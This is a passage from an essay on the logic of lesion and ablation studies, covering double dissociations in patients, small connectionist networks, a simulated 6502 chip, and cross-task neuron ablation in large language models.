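In the refusal example, the third version shows that the model's behaviour depends on at least two quantities, the threshold and how accurately the model recognises danger. Both could belong to a single classifier, so a reversed association shows that behaviour depends on more than one quantity, but not that there are two modules.

The psychologist Gregory Ashby raised a similar objection in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool for assessing the number of cognitive systems?* (2014). Researchers had developed state-trace analysis to identify data consistent with variation in a single parameter, and Ashby objected to using it to count cognitive systems. Dunn, Kalish and Newell replied in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (2014) that the method needs only nearly universal assumptions about psychological measurement and is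 clearly better than inference from dissociations. It does seem better than inference from dissociations, but even a reliable count of quantities does not establish how many systems there are.

The two quantities need not even vary independently. Dunn and Kirsner had written that only functionally independent processes could produce a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. In a slightly adapted version, the efficiency of one process is p, and the efficiency of a second process, q, depends entirely on p:

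q = 1 − p²

score on A = p + q

score on B = p

Each score rises with each process it uses. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, A rises from 1.16 to 1.25 and B from 0.2 to 0.5. When p then rises to 0.9, A falls to 1.09 while B rises to 0.9. This is a reversed association, but the processes are not modules by Sternberg's criterion of separate modifiability, because changing p always changes q.

The test can also miss modules that do exist. Suppose A and B use two entirely separate modules, but every lesion removes the same share of each. One number then describes the damage, so all the scores fall on a single rising curve. A researcher has to damage the modules unequally to detect that there are two.

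A reversed association also does not show exactly where the modules are. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) applies reversed association to brain imaging, using activity in two regions in place of scores on two tasks. Two regions might perform the same operation on inputs from different earlier modules. If one of those earlier modules changes the order of the conditions, for example by responding most to the middle one, the two later regions can show a reversed association. The finding then implies only that at least two modules exist somewhere in those regions or before them. If later regions also send signals back to earlier ones, the modules could be anywhere in the network. In a transformer, signals travel through the layers in one direction during a single pass, so a difference between two components must arise in those components or in earlier ones.

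### Systems without modules

Shallice listed several non-modular systems that can produce double dissociations when damaged. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites three of them: topographic maps, overlapping processing regions and coupled systems.

In a topographic map, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring values of some feature. The patients who are blind at different distances from the centre of gaze have damage to such a map. Henson discusses a similar case in hearing, in which cells along a strip of cortex respond best to successively higher tones. Suppose that one spot on the strip responds most to 400 Hz and another to 500 Hz, with these invented levels of activity:

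| Tone (Hz) | Activity at the 400 Hz spot | Activity at the 500 Hz spot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 1 |
| 400 | 10 | 6 |
| 500 | 6 | 10 |

Destroying one spot or the other could produce a double dissociation between hearing the 400 Hz and 500 Hz tones. The spots' activity also shows a reversed association, since both respond more to 400 Hz than to 300 Hz, but only one responds more to 500 Hz than to 400 Hz. Henson replies that whether the spots have different functions depends on the level of description. They detect different frequencies and so do different things, but the strip as a whole has one function, representing frequency.

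Overlapping processing regions can produce an equally misleading double dissociation. Suppose task A uses units 1 to 70 in a row of 100, and task B uses units 31 to 100. Deleting units 1 to 30 harms only A, and deleting units 71 to 100 harms only B. Yet the middle 40 units serve both tasks and make up more than half of the units each uses. If other tasks use units 11 to 80, 21 to 90 and so on, the row has no natural boundaries, though with only A and B it might seem to have three distinct parts.

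A double dissociation can arise in a coupled system, where the parts affect one another so strongly that none works normally by itself. For example, two groups of units, X and Y, might each receive an outside input of 1 plus half of the other's activity, so that both settle at an activity of 2. Task A needs X to stay at 1.5 or above, and task B needs the same of Y. If a lesion makes X respond to its inputs at only 60% of the normal strength, X settles at about 1.06 and Y at about 1.53, so A fails and B survives. The same lesion to Y has the opposite effect, which completes the double dissociation. But if a lesion destroys X entirely, Y falls to 1 and both tasks fail. Each task therefore depends on both groups, although the partial lesions make the tasks look independent.

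### A network that draws loops and spirals

Shallice doubted that a network could produce a strong double dissociation if each task was spread across the whole network. Charles Wood had already shown something close to one in 1978, in a small network that stored two patterns. The patterns differed at only two units, and deleting one or the other of those units selectively damaged the memory of one pattern. Shallice objected that no single neuron in a brain is likely to matter so much. He said that in a convincing counterexample, each neuron should have little influence on the output before the lesion, and the dissociation should not depend on a complex procedure for picking neurons to damage in order to produce it.

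The second condition makes sense for strokes and head injuries, which do not select neurons by function. Ablation studies do select units by function, so Wood's network may model an ablation experiment fairly well but a patient poorly.

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network to meet both conditions. It produces a series of numbers, each of which depends on the previous two:

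next value = λ × current value × (1 − previous value)

A graph of each value against the previous one is a spiral if λ, the strength of feedback in the network, is below 2, and a loop if λ is above 2. In the distributed version, the average activity of a group of units represents each value, and every unit in one group connects to every unit in the next. The same units produce both the spiral and the loop, and no unit matters more than the others in its group.

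A lesion multiplies λ by a factor below 1 if it destroys mainly excitatory connections, which raise activity, and by a factor above 1 if it destroys mainly inhibitory connections, which lower activity. Suppose the network normally uses a λ of 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops.

| Lesion | λ when trying to draw a spiral | λ when trying to draw a loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95, draws a spiral | 2.05, draws a loop |
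| Factor of 0.95 | 1.85, draws a spiral | 1.95, draws a spiral instead |
| Factor of 1.05 | 2.05, draws a loop instead | 2.15, draws a loop |

One lesion abolishes loops and spares spirals, and the other does the reverse. The result passes the crossover test even though the network has no modules. Loops need strong feedback and spirals need weak feedback, so changing the feedback strength affects the two tasks in opposite directions, as in the refusal example.

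The three rows of the table contain no reversed association, so Dunn and Kirsner's test would correctly allow for a single quantity. If a more severe lesion reduced the feedback to zero, the network would draw neither figure and so do worse on both tasks than the intact network. The data would then include a reversed association, although feedback is still the only quantity that varies. The test assumes that more of the underlying quantity never switches from helping a task to harming it, but the network can draw spirals only with an intermediate amount of feedback. Researchers who use reversed association therefore need some reason to believe that this assumption holds for their tasks.

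Ganis and Chater accept that one such network does not prove that large, realistic ones behave the same way. Their two tasks are also unusual, since they are the two possible outcomes of a single setting. It is harder to see how one setting could switch a system between reading whole words and sounding out letters. They reply that the loops and spirals seem obvious only in hindsight, and that people understand complex feedback systems too poorly to trust their intuitions about them. They also suggest checking whether a person can do both tasks at once. A network of this kind cannot, so if a person can, such a network is an unlikely explanation of the dissociation.

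A single network can also show a double dissociation when the lesions differ in kind. McClelland and Lupyan (2003) describe a network that produces the past tenses of English verbs. Deleting connections mainly harmed its performance on irregular verbs, while a hearing deficit that obscured the regular ending mainly harmed its performance on regular ones.

### Chater's general argument, and what one dissociation can do

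These examples support Chater's general claim (2003) that double dissociation cannot serve as an abstract principle for discovering the structure of the mind. In the allergy example, the two tasks share nearly everything, and in the blackboard and fruit examples, they differ only in their back-up strategies. Chater adds the example of two athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin and the other from putting the shot. Each athlete can still do the other event because the two events press on different parts of the hand, even though both use the whole arm and most of the body. Chater extends the argument to brain scans, since two tasks may activate different spots even if they share nearly all their machinery.

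Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, consider systems that do have modules. They point out that the double dissociation between long-term and short-term memory is compatible with a very large array of modules, all but two of which serve both kinds of memory. The dissociation would not reveal what those two modules do or how they fit in with the rest. Bullinaria and Chater use this example to criticise a 1976 claim that double dissociations should at least yield a list of the mind's functional subsystems.

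Chater's argument defeats any general rule for inferring modules from double dissociations. It does not affect the more modest approach that Davies defends, which treats a double dissociation as one piece of evidence in an inference to the best explanation. Chater agrees that patient data can strongly constrain theories, and argues that even a single dissociation can do so if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

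*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) illustrates this with walking and running. Many people who can walk normally can hardly run, because running makes greater demands on the same parts of the body. This single dissociation is uninformative, since nearly every theory predicts it. Finding a patient who could run but not walk, however, would refute the theory that running needs everything walking needs and more.

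Chater's example is patient WB, whose phonological dyslexia made it difficult to read non-words. Bullinaria reports that simulated damage to networks with a single reading route can produce errors like those of surface dyslexia, but not those of phonological dyslexia. WB therefore counts against such models even without a second patient. Patient KF likewise counted against the hierarchical theory of memory. Each case was strong evidence because a specific theory had ruled it out in advance. A double dissociation that no serious theory rules out would be weaker evidence.

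### Modules that work in series

Even when a system has modules, a double dissociation can suggest the wrong ones. Chater and Ganis demonstrated this with a flip-flop, a small electronic circuit that stores one binary digit. A control signal switches the circuit between two tasks. In repetition, it passes on each incoming digit, and in rehearsal, it holds one digit and ignores new input.

Chater and Ganis worked out the effects of cutting each wire and of damaging each component in several ways. Five lesions stopped only repetition, nine stopped only rehearsal, and 16 stopped both. A neuropsychologist might infer one module for repetition, another for rehearsal, and a third that chooses between them and stops both tasks when it fails.

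The real circuit has no such modules. It consists of seven simple logic gates, best described at a higher level as two stages in series. The first stage passes or blocks the input, and the second stores the latest digit and outputs it. Both tasks use both stages, so damage to either stage ought to impair both tasks. The double dissociation is therefore evidence against the correct description.

The misleading pattern arises because there are many ways to damage a gate. A gate with two inputs has four input combinations and can give either output for each, so damage could turn it into any of 16 different gates. With one particular gate stuck at 0, for example, the circuit's output sticks at 1 as soon as a 1 arrives. This ruins repetition, but the circuit can still hold a digit. Other faults in the same gate have different effects, even if they leave the same number of input combinations correct.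 The crossover test assumes that a single number can describe the amount of damage, but no single number can capture these differences.

Modules in series can also produce no double dissociation. The hierarchical theory of memory is an example, although KF's case counted against it. In that theory, damage to the long-term store impairs only long-term memory, but damage to the short-term store, which comes first, impairs both short-term and long-term memory. Even if the two stores occupied different parts of the brain, performed different operations and shared no cells, a researcher would find only a single dissociation. If both tasks needed the output of both modules, the complete loss of either would stop both tasks, and there would be no dissociation.

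This is a serious possibility for language models, which process every input through a series of layers. An early component might do one well-defined job that both grammar and physics tasks depend on, such as working out which words the input contains. Ablating it would harm performance on every task in a cross-task matrix, so the component would look like a general resource.

Measurements taken between stages can show differences that don't appear in the final scores. Damaging only the second of two modules in series leaves the first module's output unchanged, whereas damaging the first changes the output of both. Researchers can rarely observe the intermediate output in a patient, but in an artificial network they can record every activation before and after the ablation.

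## Lesion experiments on systems whose structure is known

Researchers can check an inference from lesions in an artificial system whose organisation they know, whereas they cannot inspect a patient's mind directly. They damage the system, record which tasks fail, and compare the parts that the dissociations suggest with the actual parts. Chater and Ganis ran a small test of this kind on the flip-flop and concluded that double dissociations typically will not reveal the modules of an arbitrary modular system.

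Researchers know more about some of these systems than others. Engineers who design a chip know what every component does. Someone who trains a network knows which pathways exist and which tasks it has learned, but not what each unit contributes to those tasks.

### A network that reads for meaning

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, misread words as others with related meanings, such as "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and most read concrete words better than abstract ones. Box-and-arrow diagrams could explain each symptom by damage to a different box, but not why the symptoms occur together so regularly.

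Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice built a network in 1991 to test whether a single lesion could produce the mixture. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the network, which learned the meanings of 40 short words. Its 28 input units stood for letters in particular positions, and its 68 output units stood for features of meaning, such as "found on farms". Signals travelled from the letter units to the meaning units through 40 intermediate units. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, in a loop that ran for several steps. A word's first pattern of meaning could be rough, and the loop then pulled it towards the exact meaning of a known word. A stable pattern that draws in similar patterns is called an attractor.

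Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and repeated each type of lesion ten times. They counted a response only if the network's final pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's. Reading "cat" as "dog" was a semantic error, "cot" was a visual error, and "rat" was both. With one exception, every type of lesion produced all three kinds of error more often than chance.

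Damage near the letters led to relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings to relatively more semantic ones. But even damage confined to the clean-up loop produced visual errors above the chance rate. Words with similar spellings start the loop from similar patterns, so a damaged loop may pull "cat" towards the meaning of "cot". A neuropsychologist who inferred damage to a visual stage from these errors would have been wrong.

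The activity of the meaning units indicated the location of the damage better than reading accuracy did. The network read 40% of words correctly after Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, and 35% after they removed 30% of the connections leaving the letter units. They then looked at the trials on which the damaged network gave no response. The pattern of meaning was closest to the correct category, such as animals or foods, on 92% of these trials after the first lesion and 48% after the second, with 20% expected by chance.

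When Hinton and Shallice removed connections running from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words, but only 34% of the words in the next best category. In a patient, this might have suggested a separate module for food, but Hinton and Shallice had not built one. The effect did not appear after any other lesion, or after the same lesion in a second copy of the network, which had the same design but had started training from different random weights. The food words really did depend less on those connections in the first copy, but this was an accident of training and not a general feature of how such networks read.

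### Abstract and concrete words

Two patients show a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words. PW read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones. Each patient outscored the other on one type of word, so the result passes the crossover test. McClelland and Lupyan note that researchers have used this kind of double dissociation to argue for separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

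Plaut and Shallice extended the reading network so that it could also pronounce words, and Bullinaria describes the version they used to study concreteness. It had 32 letter units, 98 meaning units and 61 units for speech sounds. One layer of intermediate units connected letters to meanings, and another connected meanings to sounds. Clean-up units served both the meanings and the sounds. Each intermediate or clean-up layer had only ten units. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract, and the only built-in difference was that the concrete words had more features of meaning.

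Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used this work to challenge the common assumption that the mind is a collection of encapsulated modules, each dedicated to one function. Two lesions reproduced the pattern seen in patients PW and CAV. Removing connections between the letters and the intermediate units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections from the meaning units to their clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

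The network read every word by turning its letters into a rough meaning and then cleaning that meaning up. The two lesioned pathways did different jobs, but both types of word needed both, so neither pathway was a module for abstract words or for concrete words. A concrete word has many features that tend to occur together, so the clean-up loop can restore some of them from the others. The network comes to rely on this for concrete words and loses it when the loop is damaged. An abstract word has few features, so it gains less from the loop and depends more on an accurate signal from the letters.

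*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. This is a bigger problem for the traditional inference than the first finding, because two lesions to the same set of connections, differing only in which connections they removed, could yield a double dissociation.

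Malharin and colleagues tested whether this would happen in a simpler network, with 51 letter units connected to 113 meaning units and no intermediate layer. The meaning units were also connected to one another, and these connections replaced the clean-up loop. The network learned 60 concrete words and 20 abstract ones. The researchers trained ten versions from different random weights and made ten copies of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one kind and measured how far the resulting pattern was from the correct meaning.

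Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases, where the damage was light. Only the first result repeated Plaut's finding that lesions at one site can impair either kind of word more.

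The two sites may differ because they carry different numbers of signals to each meaning unit. A four-letter word activates only four letter units, so each meaning unit receives at most four direct signals from the letters. Losing one of them can change the outcome a great deal, and which one is lost is a matter of chance. The meaning units receive signals from many more active units through their connections with one another, so chance should matter less there. Malharin and colleagues did find less variation between simulated patients after damage to these connections.

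The researchers counted a patient as showing a selective deficit if the patient did worse on one type of word than the other by any amount, so the differences in many of the opposite cases could be small. The average effect of damage at each site is more informative than the existence of opposite cases. These averages showed that the two sets of connections had taken on different roles, which the researchers call a division of labour and "partial modularity".

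### Rules and exceptions in small networks

Plaut's network had two pathways. Bullinaria and Chater studied networks with only one, to find out whether damage could separate two tasks that shared the whole network. A single network learned both a rule and its exceptions, much as a reader learns the regular pronunciation of "mint" and the irregular pronunciation of "pint".

In 1993, Bullinaria and Chater reported an experiment on a network with eight input units, 16 units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and eight output units. Each input was a string of eight binary digits. The rule was to copy the string, except that the network had to flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. This gave 224 strings that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. The table shows some of the strongest dissociations that Bullinaria and Chater found in one typical network.

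| Damage | Errors on rule strings (%) | Errors on exceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all weights by the same factor | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4 | 84.4 |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Removing one connection | 0.4 | 50.0 |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5 | 0.0 |

Damage spread over the whole network hurt the exceptions more than the rule, but removing single units or connections could hurt the rule more. The last two rows show a clear double dissociation between two tasks that the same 16 hidden units perform.

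Bullinaria and Chater, who did not conclude that double dissociation is worthless, pointed out that the network had only about twice as many hidden units as it needed, so some units had a large influence on the output. Wood's 1978 network, in which deleting one of two units selectively damaged one of two memories, had the same weakness. Bullinaria later described the units in such networks as acting as "modules" in their own right.

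A unit can be important without having an identifiable function. Bullinaria and Chater write that the crucial units had no identifiable function on their own, and in particular did not perform the one that the double dissociation seemed to reveal. Some of the errors on exceptions were in digits that followed the ordinary copying rule. A unit that handled only exceptions should have affected only the three digits that the exceptions flip.

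Bullinaria and Chater also measured how often networks with random weights showed a dissociation between the two sets of strings. These networks had learned nothing, so they should have got about half the digits wrong in both sets. Under a standard statistical test, a difference large enough to count as a dissociation had a one-in-a-thousand probability, so about ten of 10,000 networks should have shown one, but 293 did. With a different rule, based on whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, they could find far fewer dissociations than expected from the test.

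The likely reason is that the test treats every error as independent. The exceptions are similar inputs, all beginning with 0000 or 1111, so a network that gets one wrong will tend to get others wrong too. A significance test on individual errors can therefore greatly overstate the evidence for a dissociation. Comparing a trained network with untrained ones would expose the problem.

### Why larger networks lose the exceptions first

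When Bullinaria and Chater moved to larger networks, which spread each task over many units, the double dissociations disappeared. Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* reports that randomly removing hidden units, randomly removing connections, shrinking all the weights and adding noise had very similar effects. They produced only single dissociations, in which regular items always survived more damage than equally frequent exceptions.

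Bullinaria gave a partly trained reading network extra training on one word at a time and measured the effect on how well it read "tint". Training on "dint" helped, because the two words need the same weight changes for their shared ending. Training on "pint" hurt, because "pint" needs a different vowel, and training on "comb" made little difference. Over a whole vocabulary, the weight changes for regular words add up, while those for exceptions partly cancel. The network therefore learns regular words sooner and ends up with a larger margin for error on them.

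Each output unit adds up the contributions of the hidden units and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If the correct output is 1 and Bullinaria accepts anything above 0.9, the sum has to exceed 2.2. A word has "more to spare" when its sum is further above that threshold. In a large network with many small contributions, removing a random share of them shrinks the sum by about the same share. The example below uses invented sums of 10 for a regular word and 4 for an exception.

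| Connections left (%) | Sum for the regular word | Sum for the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10, correct | 4, correct |
| 50 | 5, correct | 2, wrong |
| 20 | 2, wrong | 0.8, wrong |

The exception fails once fewer than 55% of the connections remain, and the regular word fails once fewer than 22% remain. Between those points, the network reads the regular word and misreads the exception. No amount of this damage can produce the reverse pattern, because both sums shrink in proportion and the exception starts closer to the threshold.

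In a small network, the sum that determines an output may be made up of a few large contributions. A sum of 4 could consist of +9 and −5. Removing the first leaves −5 and reverses the output, while removing the second leaves +9 and makes the output more secure. Either type of word could fail, depending on which connection is removed. Bullinaria suggests checking for this by dividing each contribution by the total. Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in a network with 100. To avoid the problem, a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

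This account explains why random damage to a large network with one pathway should not easily produce a double dissociation. But random damage to a large network with modules may also fail to produce one. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that does arithmetic, with 100 units used only for long multiplication and another 100 only for long division. A lesion of five random units leaves the multiplication module intact about 24% of the time. A lesion of 20 random units leaves it intact only about 0.3% of the time, though it removes just 5% of the network. Larger random lesions will nearly always damage both modules, and the scores may look much like those of a network without modules.

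A stroke damages cells that are close together, and nearby cells in the brain often serve the same function. Ablation studies of modern networks choose units by their effect on a task. Neither kind of damage is random with respect to function, so the disappearance of double dissociations in Bullinaria and Chater's larger networks is good evidence about random lesions but weak evidence about chosen ones.

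Bullinaria and Chater raised a further difficulty with using large trained networks as test cases. If such a network showed a double dissociation, it might be a counterexample to the inference from double dissociation to modularity, since nobody had designed any modules into it. But training might have created modules, in which case the inference would be correct. To tell which was true, researchers would need another way to identify modules, which is hard to find for a large network. The test therefore depends on knowing how training changed the network's structure.

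### Marchman's opposite result

In a study reported in 1993, the psychologist Virginia Marchman trained a network with 45 input, 45 hidden and 60 output units to turn English verbs into their past tenses. The network learned the irregular verbs quickly, and they were hard to disrupt, while the regular verbs became increasingly vulnerable to damage.

Bullinaria traced the conflict to how often the network saw each verb. Marchman presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, which seems reasonable because English irregular verbs tend to be common. Each presentation adds another weight change that favours the verb, so frequency protects an item in the same way as regularity. In the table of sums, enough extra training on the exception could raise its sum from 4 to 12, and the regular word would then fail first.

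To test this explanation, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, some of which appeared 20 times as often as others. At equal frequency, the regular items withstood damage better. However, the frequent irregular items were learned faster than the rare regular ones and survived more damage, as in Marchman's network. Bullinaria concludes that Marchman mistook a frequency effect for a regularity effect. The explanation is convincing because one network reproduces both results with only the frequencies changed.

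Bullinaria then varied the ratio between the two frequencies over five orders of magnitude and found that a suitable choice could produce almost any dissociation. At a ratio of about 30, light damage mainly affected the regular items and heavy damage mainly affected the irregular ones. This pattern alone is a resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two types of item at different rates. Bullinaria combined the two kinds of damage at carefully chosen levels and obtained a crossover double dissociation in a fully distributed network with no modules.

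This corrected the earlier conclusion that such networks allow only single dissociations. The exception is narrow because it requires two opposing influences in close balance and two kinds of lesion. But the balance may be less artificial than it sounds. Bullinaria cites work by Mary Hare and Jeffrey Elman on language change, which found that irregular words tend to become regular or disappear unless people use them often. Natural language therefore tends to pair irregularity with high frequency. Researchers comparing two sets of words, or two sets of tasks taken from ordinary text, need to check that both sets are equally common in the training data before attributing a dissociation to their content.

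Retraining after the damage can also change the result. Bullinaria and Chater found that in networks with barely enough units, retraining could create a dissociation, remove one or reverse its direction. Networks with plenty of spare units recovered completely, leaving no dissociation.

### Do Plaut and Bullinaria disagree?

Plaut's title describes double dissociation without modularity, while Bullinaria argued that properly distributed networks do not produce double dissociation, except in the special case of balanced frequencies. Bullinaria maintains that the two positions are compatible and differ only on whether to call Plaut's two lesion sites "modules".

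The word "module" has caused confusion. Bullinaria contrasts Fodor's modules, which are innate, hard-wired and encapsulated, with Max Coltheart's, which need not have any of these properties, and suggests that everyone might do better to avoid the term. Plaut's later paper *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* asks what a related term, "functional architecture", means. It used to mean a set of discrete components joined by pathways, each with its own function or type of information. Plaut's reading network fits part of that description because it has distinct layers and pathways, but its parts are not each dedicated to one of the two types of word in the double dissociation.

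Most of the dispute disappears when the claims are stated separately. Plaut and Bullinaria both accept selective dependence, since abstract words depended more on the connections from the letters and concrete words more on the clean-up loop. Neither believes that the two types of word had separate parts of the network, because every word used both pathways. The pathways did carry out separate computations, but on both types of word: one produced a rough meaning and the other refined it. The double dissociation correctly indicated that the two sites did different work, but it would have misled anyone who concluded that one site was for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

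Even with the terminology settled, Bullinaria's explanation covers the average difference between Plaut's two sites but not the opposite deficits that random lesions produced at a single site. If those deficits came from a few influential connections in a network with layers of ten units, they should become rarer as the layers grow. If they persisted in a much larger network, that would count against Bullinaria's account. The simpler network of Malharin and colleagues does not settle the question, because so few of its letter units are active for each word. A direct test would be to train Plaut's design with several hundred units in each layer and repeat the lesions.

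### The spread of outcomes over many lesions

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) built a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and it produced apparent double dissociations when damaged. They argue that these were the tails of a bell curve. Random lesions of the same size vary in their effects, so among many lesions, a few will by chance hurt one task much more than the other.

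Suppose researchers lesion 1,000 copies of a network and subtract each copy's score on task B from its score on task A. If the differences follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 23 copies will do at least 20 points better on A, and about 23 will do at least 20 points better on B. A journal article describing one copy from each group would look like good evidence for two mechanisms.

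The two tasks do not have to be equally resistant to damage. If A survives damage better by 10 points on average, with the same spread, then about 159 of the 1,000 copies will do at least 20 points better on A, and about one will do at least 20 points better on B. The usual logic of double dissociation requires only one case in the reverse direction.

Plaut and Shallice wrote in 1993 that CAV was the only patient known to have read abstract words better than concrete ones, although dozens of people with deep dyslexia had been described. CAV may have been in the tail of a distribution, or may have been one of the few people whose damage mainly affected the clean-up process. Neither this single case nor another patient with the usual pattern can distinguish between these possibilities.

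Two kinds of chance contribute to the spread, and each needs a different check. One is the choice of test items. If a damaged network would get 70% of all possible items right on both tasks, the difference between its scores on two 20-item tests will have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a 20-point gap would be unremarkable. With 200 items in each test, the standard deviation falls to less than 5 points. Testing the same damaged network on new items would show whether the gap came from the choice of items.

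The other kind of chance is in the lesion itself. A network that happened to lose connections important to task B will keep doing badly at B, even on new test items. This selective deficit is real, but it may be poor evidence of how tasks are divided within the intact network. To assess that, researchers have to make many lesions of the same size and look at the whole distribution of deficits. They can lesion a network thousands of times, which neuropsychologists can't do with a stroke. If a single mechanism serves both tasks, the distribution should have one hump, with the extreme cases in its tails. Two parts that each serve one task could produce two humps, provided that most lesions fall mainly in one part or the other.

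Juola and Plunkett's objection is most damaging when researchers select the cases after seeing the scores. It is weaker against Plaut's result, because the averages at his two lesion sites differed in opposite directions, and the tails of one distribution cannot explain a difference between two averages. The tails also cannot easily explain cases in which a lesion at one location has the same selective effect every time.

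### Lesions to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the approach to a computer chip. They used a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor found in several home computers and games consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Its workings were fully known because engineers had designed every part. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

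Jonas and Kording lesioned the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, by fixing each in a single state, and checked whether each game could still start.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| One or two games failed | 385 |

Some of the transistors in the last group mattered to only one game. A lesion to one of these could stop Donkey Kong and spare Space Invaders, and a lesion to another could do the reverse. The chip has no part dedicated to either game, though by the usual reasoning these results would imply one for each. Jonas and Kording explain that the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A transistor can matter to a single game because only that game, while starting up, uses a particular instruction or sends a particular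 combination of signals through that part of the circuit.

The selective dependence is again real, since Donkey Kong needs those transistors and Space Invaders does not, at least for starting up. The mistake is to name a part after the task that fails without it. The full counts are also more informative than any pair of lesions. Of the 1,945 transistors that mattered to at least one game, 1,560, or 80%, mattered to all three, which indicates that the games share most of their circuitry.

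One could reply that a chip is a poor stand-in for a trained network. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, and the games differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor, so a part dedicated to one game would have been surprising. In a trained network, the same weights hold both the general machinery and what the network has learned about each task. Training can therefore create parts that serve mainly one task, as it did in the networks of Csordás and colleagues, which learned two separate adders.

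The chip is also much more brittle than a large network, which usually keeps working after losing a single unit. Removing any one of nearly half the chip's transistors stops all three games. By the standard that Bullinaria and Chater applied to their own small networks, misleading double dissociations should appear in a circuit where losing one component can stop everything. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often they appear in large trained networks.

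Jonas and Kording accept that processors and brains differ in many ways, but deny that these differences excuse the method's failure. The chip is simpler than a brain, its parts are fully observable, and it has a modular organisation, with separate circuits for storing numbers, doing arithmetic and decoding instructions. If lesions cannot reveal that organisation under such good conditions, researchers need a reason to expect them to work better in other systems.

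The choice of tasks partly explains these results. Starting a video game involves thousands of instructions that use nearly all of the chip's circuits, so a failure to start gives little evidence of which operation went wrong. Short programs that differ in one operation, such as one that adds two numbers and another that only moves them between locations, would have isolated the arithmetic circuit much better. Plaut's experiment has the same limitation, since abstract and concrete words both require every stage of reading. In both studies, the researchers sorted the tests by game or type of word, although the systems were divided by operation.

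## Cross-task ablation of neurons in trained networks

Jonas and Kording could compare their lesion results with a complete circuit diagram. Nobody has such a diagram for a trained network, so researchers who want to ablate the units used for grammar first have to find them. Some look for units that are active during a task, some for units whose activity changes the answer, and some for any lesion that produces a chosen symptom. The search method affects what a dissociation between the identified parts can show.

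### Earlier searches for specialised parts

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input over several time steps, on many tasks at once (20, according to *A tale of two lexica*). Han and colleagues report that the networks developed groups of units that were each active during only one task, although nobody had assigned units to tasks.

Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned two separate adders, searched for weights instead of units. They gave each trained weight a score that set its chance of being kept. Their algorithm then repeatedly deleted weights at random according to these chances and adjusted the scores to improve performance on one task. A penalty pushed the scores down, so a weight survived only if it helped enough with the task. The surviving weights form a mask. They separated the two adders by inverting this mask, which deletes the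 surviving weights and keeps the rest.

*A tale of two lexica* describes how Dobs and colleagues (2022) compared two networks of the same design, one trained to recognize faces and the other to recognize objects. Each did worse than the other at the task it had not learned. Han and colleagues describe another result from the same work, in which networks trained on both tasks split into one subnetwork for faces and one for objects. The comparison suggests that they may split because features that suit one task suit the other less well.

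Specialisation can also arise without training on separate tasks. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* examined a vision network that had learned only to tell images apart. Some of its units responded selectively to faces and others to scenes, and silencing each group produced a different recognition deficit.

### How Han and colleagues chose units

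Han and colleagues extended this kind of work to six language models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Brain studies suggest that people use different networks of brain regions for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues sorted their 46 tasks into the same four domains to see whether the models were organised in a similar way. They note that many of these tasks have not been tested in brain studies, so some of the sorting is a hypothesis.

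Each task consists of minimal pairs, in which a small change to the problem changes the correct answer.

| Domain | Tasks | Original problem and answer | Alternative problem and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The keys on the table: are | The key on the table: is |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129: 3 | 130 − 129: 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Light on rough charcoal: absorbs | Light on a shiny steel blade: reflects |
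| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won a competition: joyful | Ali lost a competition: sad |

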